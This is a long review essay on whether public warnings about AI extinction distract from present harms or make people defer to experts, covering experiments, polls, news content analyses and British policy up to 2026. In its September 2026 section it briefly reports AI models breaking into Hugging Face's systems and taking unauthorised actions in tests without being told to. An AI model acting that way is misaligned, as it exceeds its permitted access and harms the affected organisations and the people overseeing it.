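Participants read five headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards. News readers have been seeing warnings about AI for more than three years, often alongside stories about other AI risks. An experiment lasting a few minutes cannot show whether repeated warnings have a larger effect than a single set or whether people stop noticing them.

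The control group read nothing, so the experiments show what happens when someone reads about extinction in addition to their normal news. Critics are often concerned about a story on extinction replacing one on biased software. To measure the effect of that replacement, researchers would have to compare people who read the extinction headlines with people who read the headlines about present harms. Reading about extinction could leave concern about bias unchanged, while a story about bias would have raised it.

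Rating scales also let people call every risk serious. Someone can give both extinction and deepfakes 9 out of 10, but cannot read about both at once. Research on COVID-19 suggests that people can take on a new worry without worrying less about others, even though their attention is limited. If so, ratings could stay high while people spend less time on present harms. Hoes and Gilardi collected some other measures, including a ranking of outcomes and whether people signed a petition, but they based their published conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

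The experiments provide no evidence about whether people defer to experts. Participants read news headlines, and nobody compared the effect of a warning from Geoffrey Hinton with the effect of the same warning from Sam Altman or an unnamed reporter. Hoes and Gilardi also did not ask whether people were content to leave AI to specialists.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, reaches a similar view. It describes the Zurich results as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, which leaves open whether warnings affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. It contrasts the results with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms, though the two are compatible. Hoes was careful in the university's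 press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

### A talk at Harvard

Some people have heard a much longer warning than five headlines. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. He took about 13 minutes to set out the case that very advanced AI threatens human extinction. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments. Soares also answered questions from the audience.

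For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

The medians make the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The table shows how the change depended on what people had heard before.

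| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views changed most, and none of the ten self-described experts became more worried. That fits Field's finding that short articles on AI safety did not clearly change AI researchers' views, but ten people are too few to establish a pattern.

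The results do not show why newcomers changed their minds. Some may have weighed the arguments and found them convincing, while others may have deferred to Soares because he has studied the subject for years. Both groups would have given the same answers. People who already know a subject have less reason to change their minds in either way.

The study also has more ordinary limitations. The audience was self-selected, and before the talk 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study had no comparison group. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to report more concern after the talk, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares, who gave the talk and co-wrote the study, also had an interest in the result. The survey included no questions about present harms, so it cannot show whether those 29 people became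 less concerned about them.

### Which warnings people say would move them

A warning can convince people without making them do anything. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

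In a survey on 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people compared 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. A person therefore saw each message three or four times on average, alongside different messages. A message scored above zero if people picked it as most compelling more often than as least compelling, and below zero if the reverse was true.

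Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and existential risk scored lowest. The messages about children were the most consistent, and all three did well. The mental health score was low mainly because of one message about a chatbot therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero.

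Existential risk did badly with nearly every group, though the abstract's description of it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is slightly too strong. In the detailed results, it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The theme also had only three messages, and the mental health results show how much one poor message can lower a theme's result.

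This kind of comparison shows which of the 18 messages people prefer, but not how many people any of them would prompt to act. One message has to come last even if all 18 would prompt many people to act, and the ranking could look the same if none would. Weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk, so people do not seem to reject every message about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that current worries about global security helped the weapons theme, which would also fit their view that people respond to dangers they can picture.

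Trippenbach and colleagues argue that existential risk did badly for psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. The Zurich results are some evidence against the idea that people simply ignore messages about extinction, because those headlines changed what participants believed. People can believe a warning without thinking it a good reason to write to a politician.

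Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners as well as researchers. They take the risk of extinction seriously and want the public to press for stronger rules on AI. Their strategy is to win support by appealing to concerns about jobs and children, then use it to push for safety testing, audits and liability rules that would also cover catastrophic risks. They have a reason to want evidence that talking about present harms can build a movement, but no obvious motive to make existential risk look unpopular. They also admit that such campaigns could end with shallow measures, such as parental controls for chatbots.

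The message test suggests a form of distraction that the Zurich experiments could not detect. If warnings of extinction take up airtime that would otherwise go to jobs or children, campaigners may win less support for action of any kind, without anyone becoming less worried about present harms. But a message that motivates few people is unlikely to draw supporters away from other AI causes.

### Stated concern and action

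In the Seismic test, people chose between messages but did not have to act on them. Seismic's focus groups cast doubt on how well such preferences predict action. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw a threat to those jobs as a political matter, and they often felt that it was up to them to retrain.

A larger experiment compared what people said with what they did. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a made-up political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation, and a control group read none. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. Participants could then choose a petition to support and, at the end of the survey, follow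 a link to sign it on Change.org.

Almost 43% said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% did, even though they could reach it with one click. The gap between intention and action would probably be wider for writing to a politician, which takes more effort.

The statements changed opinions more than behaviour. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But people who read the optimistic or balanced statement were about three points less willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that political messages about AI reduced mobilisation overall. This suggests that a warning can make people want more regulation without making them more likely to campaign for it.

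Expert predictions about jobs had a similarly limited effect in an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024, they gave some of 2,440 US adults a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group got no date. According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three groups given a date were, taken together, more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group. They were no more likely to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining.

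Nearer dates did not make people more worried. Only the 2060 prediction clearly raised worry about job loss on its own, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found a distant date more believable than an imminent one, but they did not test how credible the experts seemed, so this remains a guess. The finding would be worth checking again, because the 2026 prediction must have seemed very bold in March 2024 and AI has improved a great deal since.

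In this experiment, experts warned of a harm close to people's own lives, yet readers' support for new policies did not change. Readers may have been leaving the problem to others, as the deference claim predicts, but they may equally have doubted the forecast, disliked the policies on offer or already had firm opinions. The result is consistent with each of these explanations.

### Whether it matters who gives the warning

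To study deference, researchers need to vary the source of a message while keeping its content the same. If people respond more to the same words from a scientist than from a stranger, the difference comes from the source. Few experiments on AI risk have varied the source in this way.

The closest design comes from China. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Meijuan Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in April 2026 with 635 adults. Each person looked for 40 seconds at a mock post about an AI risk on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The post came from one of six sources: scientists, AI companies, the government, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI. The risk was either visible or invisible. Participants rated the credibility of the post, their fear of AI, and their trust in AI and in science.

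These data can show whether people find AI warnings more believable from scientists than from companies. They are less useful for testing the deference claim, because Zhang did not measure whether people became less concerned about other AI risks or less willing to act. Also, only about 53 people read each of the 12 versions (six sources for each of two types of risk), so small differences between sources would be hard to detect.

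*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with Americans that also varied both the content and the source of messages. The messages were about AI's effect on the environment, a present harm. The experiment could help show which sources people believe about energy use, but not how a warning about extinction affects concern about other problems.

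Experts can also influence people by showing that they agree with each other, as the Center for AI Safety hoped to do with its one-sentence statement. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments on such messages. Reading that scientists agreed made people think there was more agreement, which gave them more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. Those beliefs and that hope increased their support for AI research and their willingness to raise awareness. Hope had a stronger effect on people who thought scientists could work together effectively.

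These experiments concerned AI's benefits, so the results may not apply to warnings. They are weak evidence that trusting scientists doesn't simply make people passive, since a message about scientific agreement made participants more willing to tell others. The message had this effect by making people more hopeful, and a warning might work differently. Readers who learn that experts agree on a danger, and who think those experts can work together to deal with it, might feel more hopeful and do less.

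Experts may have more influence on politicians than on the public. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators about AI policy. Compared with emails that only described the organisation, those containing expert information increased engagement by 28%, and those telling a story by 34%. Ethical arguments engaged legislators as much as economic ones. The experiment shows that specialists can attract lawmakers' attention to AI directly, but the emails did not warn of extinction, and interest in an email may not lead to legislation.

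No independent team appears to have repeated the Zurich experiments, so the best check on their results is Hoes and Gilardi's own third study. Published experiments also don't appear to have tested whether people's concern about present harms, or their action on them, depends on which experts warn of extinction or how many of them agree.

### How to test the deference claim

A suitable experiment would have to test warnings and reassurances separately, because any distraction from present problems would depend on alarm, while any deference to experts would depend on reassurance. Researchers could write a warning that AI may cause extinction and an assurance that specialists are working to keep AI safe, then present each one with no source, as the view of university AI researchers, or as the view of company heads. A control group would read about something unrelated, for seven groups in total.

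| Comparison | What the result would mean |
|---|---|
| Unsourced warning and control | Less action on present harms after the warning would support the distraction claim |
| Unsourced assurance and control | Less action after the assurance would show that reassurance itself makes people passive |
| Expert assurance and unsourced assurance | Less action when experts give the assurance would support the deference claim |
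| University researchers and company heads | A difference would show which experts people rely on |
| Expert warning and unsourced warning | More action when experts give the warning would show that trust in experts can mobilise people |

Before reading any message, participants would state how much they trusted each type of expert. If people are deferring to experts, assurances should have the most effect on those who trust the expert giving them. To distinguish deference from persuasion by a good argument, researchers could give some readers a sound reason for the expert's view and others an obviously weak one. People who are assessing the reasons should respond less to the weak one, while people who are deferring should accept both equally.

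Experiments should mainly measure what people do about a present harm. Participants could choose which articles to read from a list covering many AI risks, split a small payment between charities, or sign a real petition against deepfakes or biased hiring software. Asking them to also rate how much each harm worries them would show whether changes in worry come with changes in action. A follow-up several weeks later would show whether any effect lasts.

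Such an experiment would have to be large if it relied on petitions. Suppose 3% of people sign one, as in Battiston and colleagues' study, and an expert's assurance lowers that to 2%. Researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, or nearly 27,000 in all seven groups. An experiment that asked people to split a payment would need fewer, because everyone makes a choice and small changes in the amounts are easier to measure. Researchers could run a cheaper first version with only the control group, the group given an assurance from no source, and the group given one from university researchers, which are enough to test the central prediction.

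## News coverage and opinion after expert warnings

Outside experiments, people see warnings alongside other news, and researchers can only look at what journalists published, what people searched for and what they told pollsters. Until late 2024, existential risk was a small part of the news about AI's harms. In September 2026 it became a leading story, and most Americans polled that month said they were concerned about human survival. They were just as keen for the government to protect jobs, and few trusted the heads of AI companies.

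### What AI news covered up to 2024

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos analysed English-language news about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. This period includes the launch of ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify 16,312 articles that mentioned at least one negative effect of AI and to sort those effects into categories they had tested by hand on a smaller sample.

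| Type of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job loss, financial instability, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes, weapons instructions | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
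| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining for hardware | 1.9% |

The shares add up to 115% because an article could mention several kinds of risk. Economic harm appeared in about 25% of the articles, more than three times as many as existential risk. Existential risk had a slightly larger share in Europe (9.0%) than in North America (6.7%), and in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%).

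These figures limit how much coverage of other harms the warnings can have displaced in this sample. About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk. If each of them replaced an article about another harm and mentioned no other harm itself, the news sites would otherwise have run 16,312 articles on other harms instead of about 15,130, an increase of 8%. The real loss was probably smaller, because some of the 1,180 articles must have discussed other harms too, and some would have replaced articles unrelated to AI.

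An average over nearly three years can hide a short period in which extinction dominated the news, such as the weeks after the one-sentence statement of May 2023. It also gives a front-page story and a brief item equal weight. Because the figures pool the whole period, they cannot show whether the number of stories on present harms fell after the 2023 statements, which is the evidence the distraction claim most needs. A falling share of coverage would not prove the claim either, since the share can fall while the number of stories grows. Grunewald (2023) concluded in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* that distraction was unlikely, but that was in December 2023, only seven months after the May statement.

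The method has weaknesses too. The researchers could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they looked for, partly because of paywalls, so the sample leaves out much of the subscription press. GPT-4o often disagreed with the human coders, and the researchers kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the examples the coders had marked. In about 15% of test cases, it chose a plainly wrong category. Such errors distort a small category like existential risk more than a large one. Some of the "societal" risks were also speculative, such as AI-designed financial products that no human can understand, so the first row of the table includes more than present harms.

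These data give some support to critics who complain that the environment is neglected. Nearly four times as many articles mentioned existential risk as mentioned AI's environmental harms. But privacy and discrimination also came up far more often than the environment.

The same three researchers used different categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers 12,385 articles from six countries. In the United States, 37% of the articles mentioned socioeconomic or environmental harm, 31% malicious use, 20% discrimination or toxic content, and 20% the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The last category includes stories about unreliable chatbots as well as loss of control, so its 20% can't be compared directly with the 7% for loss of control in the larger study. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about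 unreliable chatbots, while right-leaning ones wrote more about extinction and loss of control. The two studies use the same news database and cover the same period, so their agreement that coverage is mostly about other harms is not independent confirmation.

The six-country study also shows why a count of stories about "bias" is of little use on its own. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36% of articles from right-leaning American outlets, compared with 25% from left-leaning ones. The right-leaning coverage included complaints that Google's Gemini model had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported that mortgage software discriminated against applicants of colour and that police had wrongly arrested a pregnant woman after a false facial-recognition match. Both kinds of article count as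 coverage of a present harm, but only the second kind deals with what Hanna and Bender wanted regulators to address.

Fear of losing control of AI was in the news long before 2023. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, cites a 2017 analysis by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of 30 years of *New York Times* articles. Fast and Horvitz found growing concern about loss of control alongside growing hope for benefits such as better health care. The open letters therefore added to an existing theme, which makes their effect on coverage harder to measure.

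### What people searched for

Online search data give some idea of what readers wanted to know. Trippenbach and colleagues, whose message test found that existential risk motivated Americans least, also looked at search trends. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the pause letter, the one-sentence statement and the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose as the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, especially that of Adam Raine, an American teenager whose parents sued OpenAI.

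Trippenbach and colleagues think the story had this effect because any parent can imagine losing a child, while extinction seems abstract. If they are right, one well-documented present harm led more people to look up AI regulation than any of the experts' warnings did. The pattern also counts against a simple version of the distraction claim. Hardly anyone was searching for AI regulation before the warnings appeared, so the warnings cannot have drawn many people away from it.

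Search trends are a rough guide, though. They usually show interest relative to the highest point on the chart, so "near zero" may still mean many thousands of searches. Someone alarmed by the 2023 statement might have searched for "Geoffrey Hinton" or "is AI dangerous" rather than "AI extinction". The rise in August 2025 also came from a single wave of news, and it suited the researchers' campaign strategy.

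A June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation supports the same conclusion. It covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In a ranking of problems, they put the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In various polls, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, and that share had held steady. After two years of warnings, the public was therefore quite concerned about AI but saw little urgency. Worry about extinction had not pushed other problems aside, because AI as a whole still ranked low.

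### The warnings of September 2026

The next wave of warnings was much larger. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. According to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press but admit their fear in private.

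Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that their support made this resignation unusual. Several researchers had left laboratories with similar warnings before, but colleagues who stayed had not publicly endorsed them.

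A few days earlier, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said AI was entering a frightening phase that might be hard to control. Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for slower development of advanced AI. President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings and argued that a slowdown would help China.

A lot else was happening at the same time:

- OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems over the summer, and Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions during tests.
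- Both companies had paused some training while they investigated, although OpenAI said that it had begun to train a much more powerful model on 28 August.
- On the day of Coxon's announcement, OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models.
- The July letter from laboratory employees had gathered more than 1,300 signatures.
- Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.
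- Data centres had become an issue in the campaigns for the US midterm elections in November.

The cyberattack on Hugging Face was both a present harm and evidence for people who worry about losing control of AI, because nobody had told the models to do it. People who became more worried about AI in September may have been reacting to the attack rather than to anything Coxon wrote.

### Whom journalists quoted

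The two large content analyses count the subjects of articles but not their sources. An older British study, *An Industry-Led Debate* by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the University of Oxford, did count sources. In 2018, about a third of the people and organisations in British articles about AI came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT and covers only one country, so it cannot show which sources appear in coverage today.

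The first reports of Coxon's resignation relied heavily on insiders. VandeHei and Allen, writing for the news site Axios, quoted the three Anthropic researchers by name and gave one sentence to unnamed critics, who say that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract favourable rules. VandeHei and Allen wrote that "these vague warnings are impossible to validate or appraise", but still thought it reckless not to take the warnings seriously, because the insiders see models that the public has not seen.

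This is close to Hardwig's argument for deference. But Hardwig made an exception for experts who stand to gain, and the companies were about to sell shares.

Other journalists did more to test the warning. Nolan compared Hubinger's estimate with AI Impacts' survey of researchers and described the companies' plans to list on the stock market. But her headline and Chivers's (2026), *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, both repeated Coxon's phrase. Two weeks later, Linehan (2026) complained in the *Irish Times* article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that coverage of the debate left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

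Critics also revived the distraction claim. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts people from data centres and the use of AI in war while technology executives grow rich. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of spending weeks falsely telling the public that software had reached human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. Bode accepted that hasty use of AI could kill on a large scale, but said the coverage was not about that.

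Neither writer counted stories, so their articles are better evidence of their irritation with the coverage than of what it contained. Lennard wrote about present harms in reply to a warning about extinction, which shows that such a warning can also prompt coverage of those harms. Politicians were paying plenty of attention to data centres, one of the harms she named. It is still unclear whether reporting on bias, fraud or deepfakes fell that month, but a weekly count of articles could answer that.

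### Polls that asked the same question twice

Most polls from September 2026 asked a question once, which gives no indication of change. A few repeated an earlier question.

Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September, twelve days after Coxon's announcement. It found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, and 11% thought the effect was positive. The headline is accurate, since 39% was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March. But the 3-point rise since August could be chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 percentage points, and if the August poll had the same margin, the margin on the difference is about 4 points (the square root of 3² + 3²).

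Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found even less movement. It reported that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the reverse, little changed from March. The question concerns everyday life, so an extinction warning might raise other fears without changing people's answers. But if the warnings had made people lose interest in ordinary harms, the share expecting such harms should have dropped.

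YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares Americans' answers to the same question in 2023 and 2026. This longer comparison shows a clearer change, though only among liberals.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Similar in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
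| Liberals concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in 2026 |
| Conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in 2026 |

Conservatives and liberals had seen much the same news about AI's capabilities over those three years, but only liberals became more worried. Party loyalty is one possible explanation, since Trump has played down the danger and promoted rapid development. Walter's remark that AI had not become politicised in the United States may be going out of date. If so, people's reactions to experts' warnings will depend increasingly on which politicians agree with the experts.

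In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern after a week of warnings in September. In June, before the warnings, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) found that 81% of adults saw difficulty in telling whether news is fake as a negative effect of AI, followed by the use of personal data without consent (77%) and cybercrime (63%). In October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that people were still mainly concerned about privacy and trust, and that half of them used AI every week. The two organisations asked different questions, so small changes would not show up, but privacy evidently remained a main concern after a month of headlines about extinction.

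### What Americans said they wanted

The remaining polls each measure opinion at a single time. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) summarises a survey of 2,064 US adults that Public First carried out for Politico on 13–15 September. About 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, including 20% who called the risk significant and 17% who thought the outcome "almost certain". Respondents preferred pausing development to continuing it by 48% to 31%.

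"Almost certain" is far stronger than Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, although his estimate covered the next ten years and the poll set no date. People who chose that answer were not simply repeating the best-known insiders. Some may have reached their own conclusions, and others may have picked the strongest option to show alarm.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. They were also concerned that AI would take jobs and hopeful about its benefits for science, so fear of rogue AI had not replaced more ordinary hopes and fears.

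The best evidence on this point comes from a September survey by the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten adults thought the US government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. About as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers, so at least six in ten must have wanted both. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that most people thought limiting environmental harm was highly important, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation. They interviewed a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

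In a Quinnipiac poll that asked people to choose which concerned them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. In the same poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Many respondents therefore took the threat to survival seriously but worried more about human misuse.

The 52% is easy to overinterpret, because "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" could describe fraud and deepfakes as well as a terrorist with an AI-designed virus. The question separates human misuse from autonomous AI, but it doesn't separate present harms from existential risk. AP-NORC's comparison of workers and human control is more relevant to the distraction claim, but respondents could rate everything as important without having to prioritize.

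### Warnings without trust

The September polls offer little evidence that people were leaving AI to the companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% trusted them a lot. According to Reuters, 73% thought the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. British opinion seems similar. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons were not fans of the largest AI firms.

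Some people who distrusted the companies still believed their warnings. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant what they said, while 26% thought the statements were marketing. If both this poll and Quinnipiac's are accurate, at least a quarter of Americans believe the leaders are sincere but do not trust them. These people accept the companies' account of the danger but do not trust the companies to manage it, which is the opposite of what the deference claim requires.

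People also wanted outside limits on AI companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making the companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 91% thought it important for the United States to set limits on AI systems. In the AP-NORC survey, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and few people thought either party had an advantage on the subject. The public does not look complacent, since it is alarmed, distrusts the companies and wants rules.

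People who gave these answers may still be deferring to experts in another way. Specialists would have to write the independent standards, and someone who wants those standards may expect to have no further part in the matter. Respondents were not asked whether they would be content to let independent experts choose which harms the standards cover. As in the earlier polls, they were also not asked what they had done about the harms that worried them.

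### Why September cannot show the effect of the warnings

A before-and-after comparison can show that an event caused a change only if nothing else relevant happened in between. That was far from true in September 2026. Of the people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight, but many had presumably also heard about data centres, layoffs and the break-in at Hugging Face. There is no comparable group of Americans who heard the other news but not the warnings.

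The Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac figures hardly moved, but this does not prove that the warnings had no effect. Good news about AI in science could have offset them, or people who had been hearing warnings since 2023 may have already made up their minds. The laboratory employees' letter had also come out in July, so the baseline was not free of warnings.

Researchers could learn more from a survey already under way on 8 September. People who answered on 6 or 7 September should resemble those who answered on 9 or 10 September, except that the second group could have read Coxon's post. A jump within those few days would be much better evidence of the post's effect than a change between August and late September. Researchers would also need to ask about particular present harms, in the same words each time, and have people rank those harms against the risk of extinction.

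The polls are more useful for ruling out large changes in opinion than for explaining small ones. After weeks of coverage of extinction warnings, protecting workers tied with keeping AI under human control, so the warnings had not driven present harms from public concern. Three-quarters of Americans said that the companies were doing too little, so the warnings had not persuaded people to leave AI to them either. The results are still consistent with a change in what people read about but not in what worried them.

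## What governments did after expert warnings

Officials can neglect a problem that voters still care about, so the public's steady concern about present harms does not prove that governments kept working on them. For the distraction claim to hold, some governments must have taken up extreme risks after 2023 and, because of that, done less about bias, deepfakes or unsafe chatbots than they otherwise would have. Britain comes closest to fitting this pattern. In the European Union and the United States, lawmakers who acted on extreme risks usually acted on present harms too, and business opposition explains many of the setbacks better than distraction does.

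### Official guidance before the warnings

In *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues reviewed 200 AI guidelines and policy documents from 37 countries. Governments and private companies each wrote 24% of them, and about two-thirds date from 2017 to 2019. The team sorted the documents by the dangers that motivated them.

| Scope | Examples of the dangers | Share of documents |
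|---|---|---|
| Short-term only | Discrimination, loss of privacy, unexplained decisions | 47% |
| Short-term and long-term | Job losses, autonomous weapons, environmental damage, existential risk | 52% |
| Long-term only | Superintelligence, existential risk | About 2% |

The mixed category is so broad that it could include a document about biased software and carbon emissions, so the 52% does not mean that half the documents discussed extinction. Unlike critics such as Hanna and Bender, who worry about neglect of present problems, Corrêa and colleagues called the lack of attention to safety "alarming".

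This attention to present harms had led to few laws. About 98% of the documents offered voluntary guidance, and only 4.5% proposed binding rules (a few did both). Most governments had not passed laws on biased software before the extinction warnings, so the warnings cannot fully explain why many still lack them.

The review also fits poorly with the idea that companies prefer to talk about distant catastrophe. Companies wrote 33% of the documents that covered only short-term problems, more than their share of the whole sample, and none of the few that covered only long-term ones. But their priorities may have changed after ChatGPT. The team read documents in only five languages, and one person made the final check of every classification, so small differences between the categories mean little.

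### How Britain chose the subjects for Bletchley

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI, including fairness and a right to contest decisions. It also announced a taskforce on large AI models, whose initial aims were to build up British capabilities and encourage firms to adopt safe models. Extreme risks soon got more attention. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. According to Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits*, their joint statement listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement six days later, and on 7 June Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety.

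This sequence suggests that company heads influenced the government directly, but it does not show what persuaded Sunak, who had other reasons to hold a summit. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction for participants, limited the summit's focus to two dangers from the most advanced models: misuse, such as biological attacks or cyberattacks, and loss of control. Officials wrote that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, but thought these should be addressed by other international bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and through domestic work under the white paper.

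Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals protested in an open letter to Sunak. Signatories included Amnesty International, the British Trades Union Congress and the American trade union federation AFL-CIO. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes their complaint that the summit was a "closed door event" that focused too much on remote risks. They listed harms that people already faced, such as being "fired from your job by algorithm", unfair loan decisions and discredited predictive policing. They also argued that dealing with these harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", so they did not think that attention to present and future risks necessarily conflicted.

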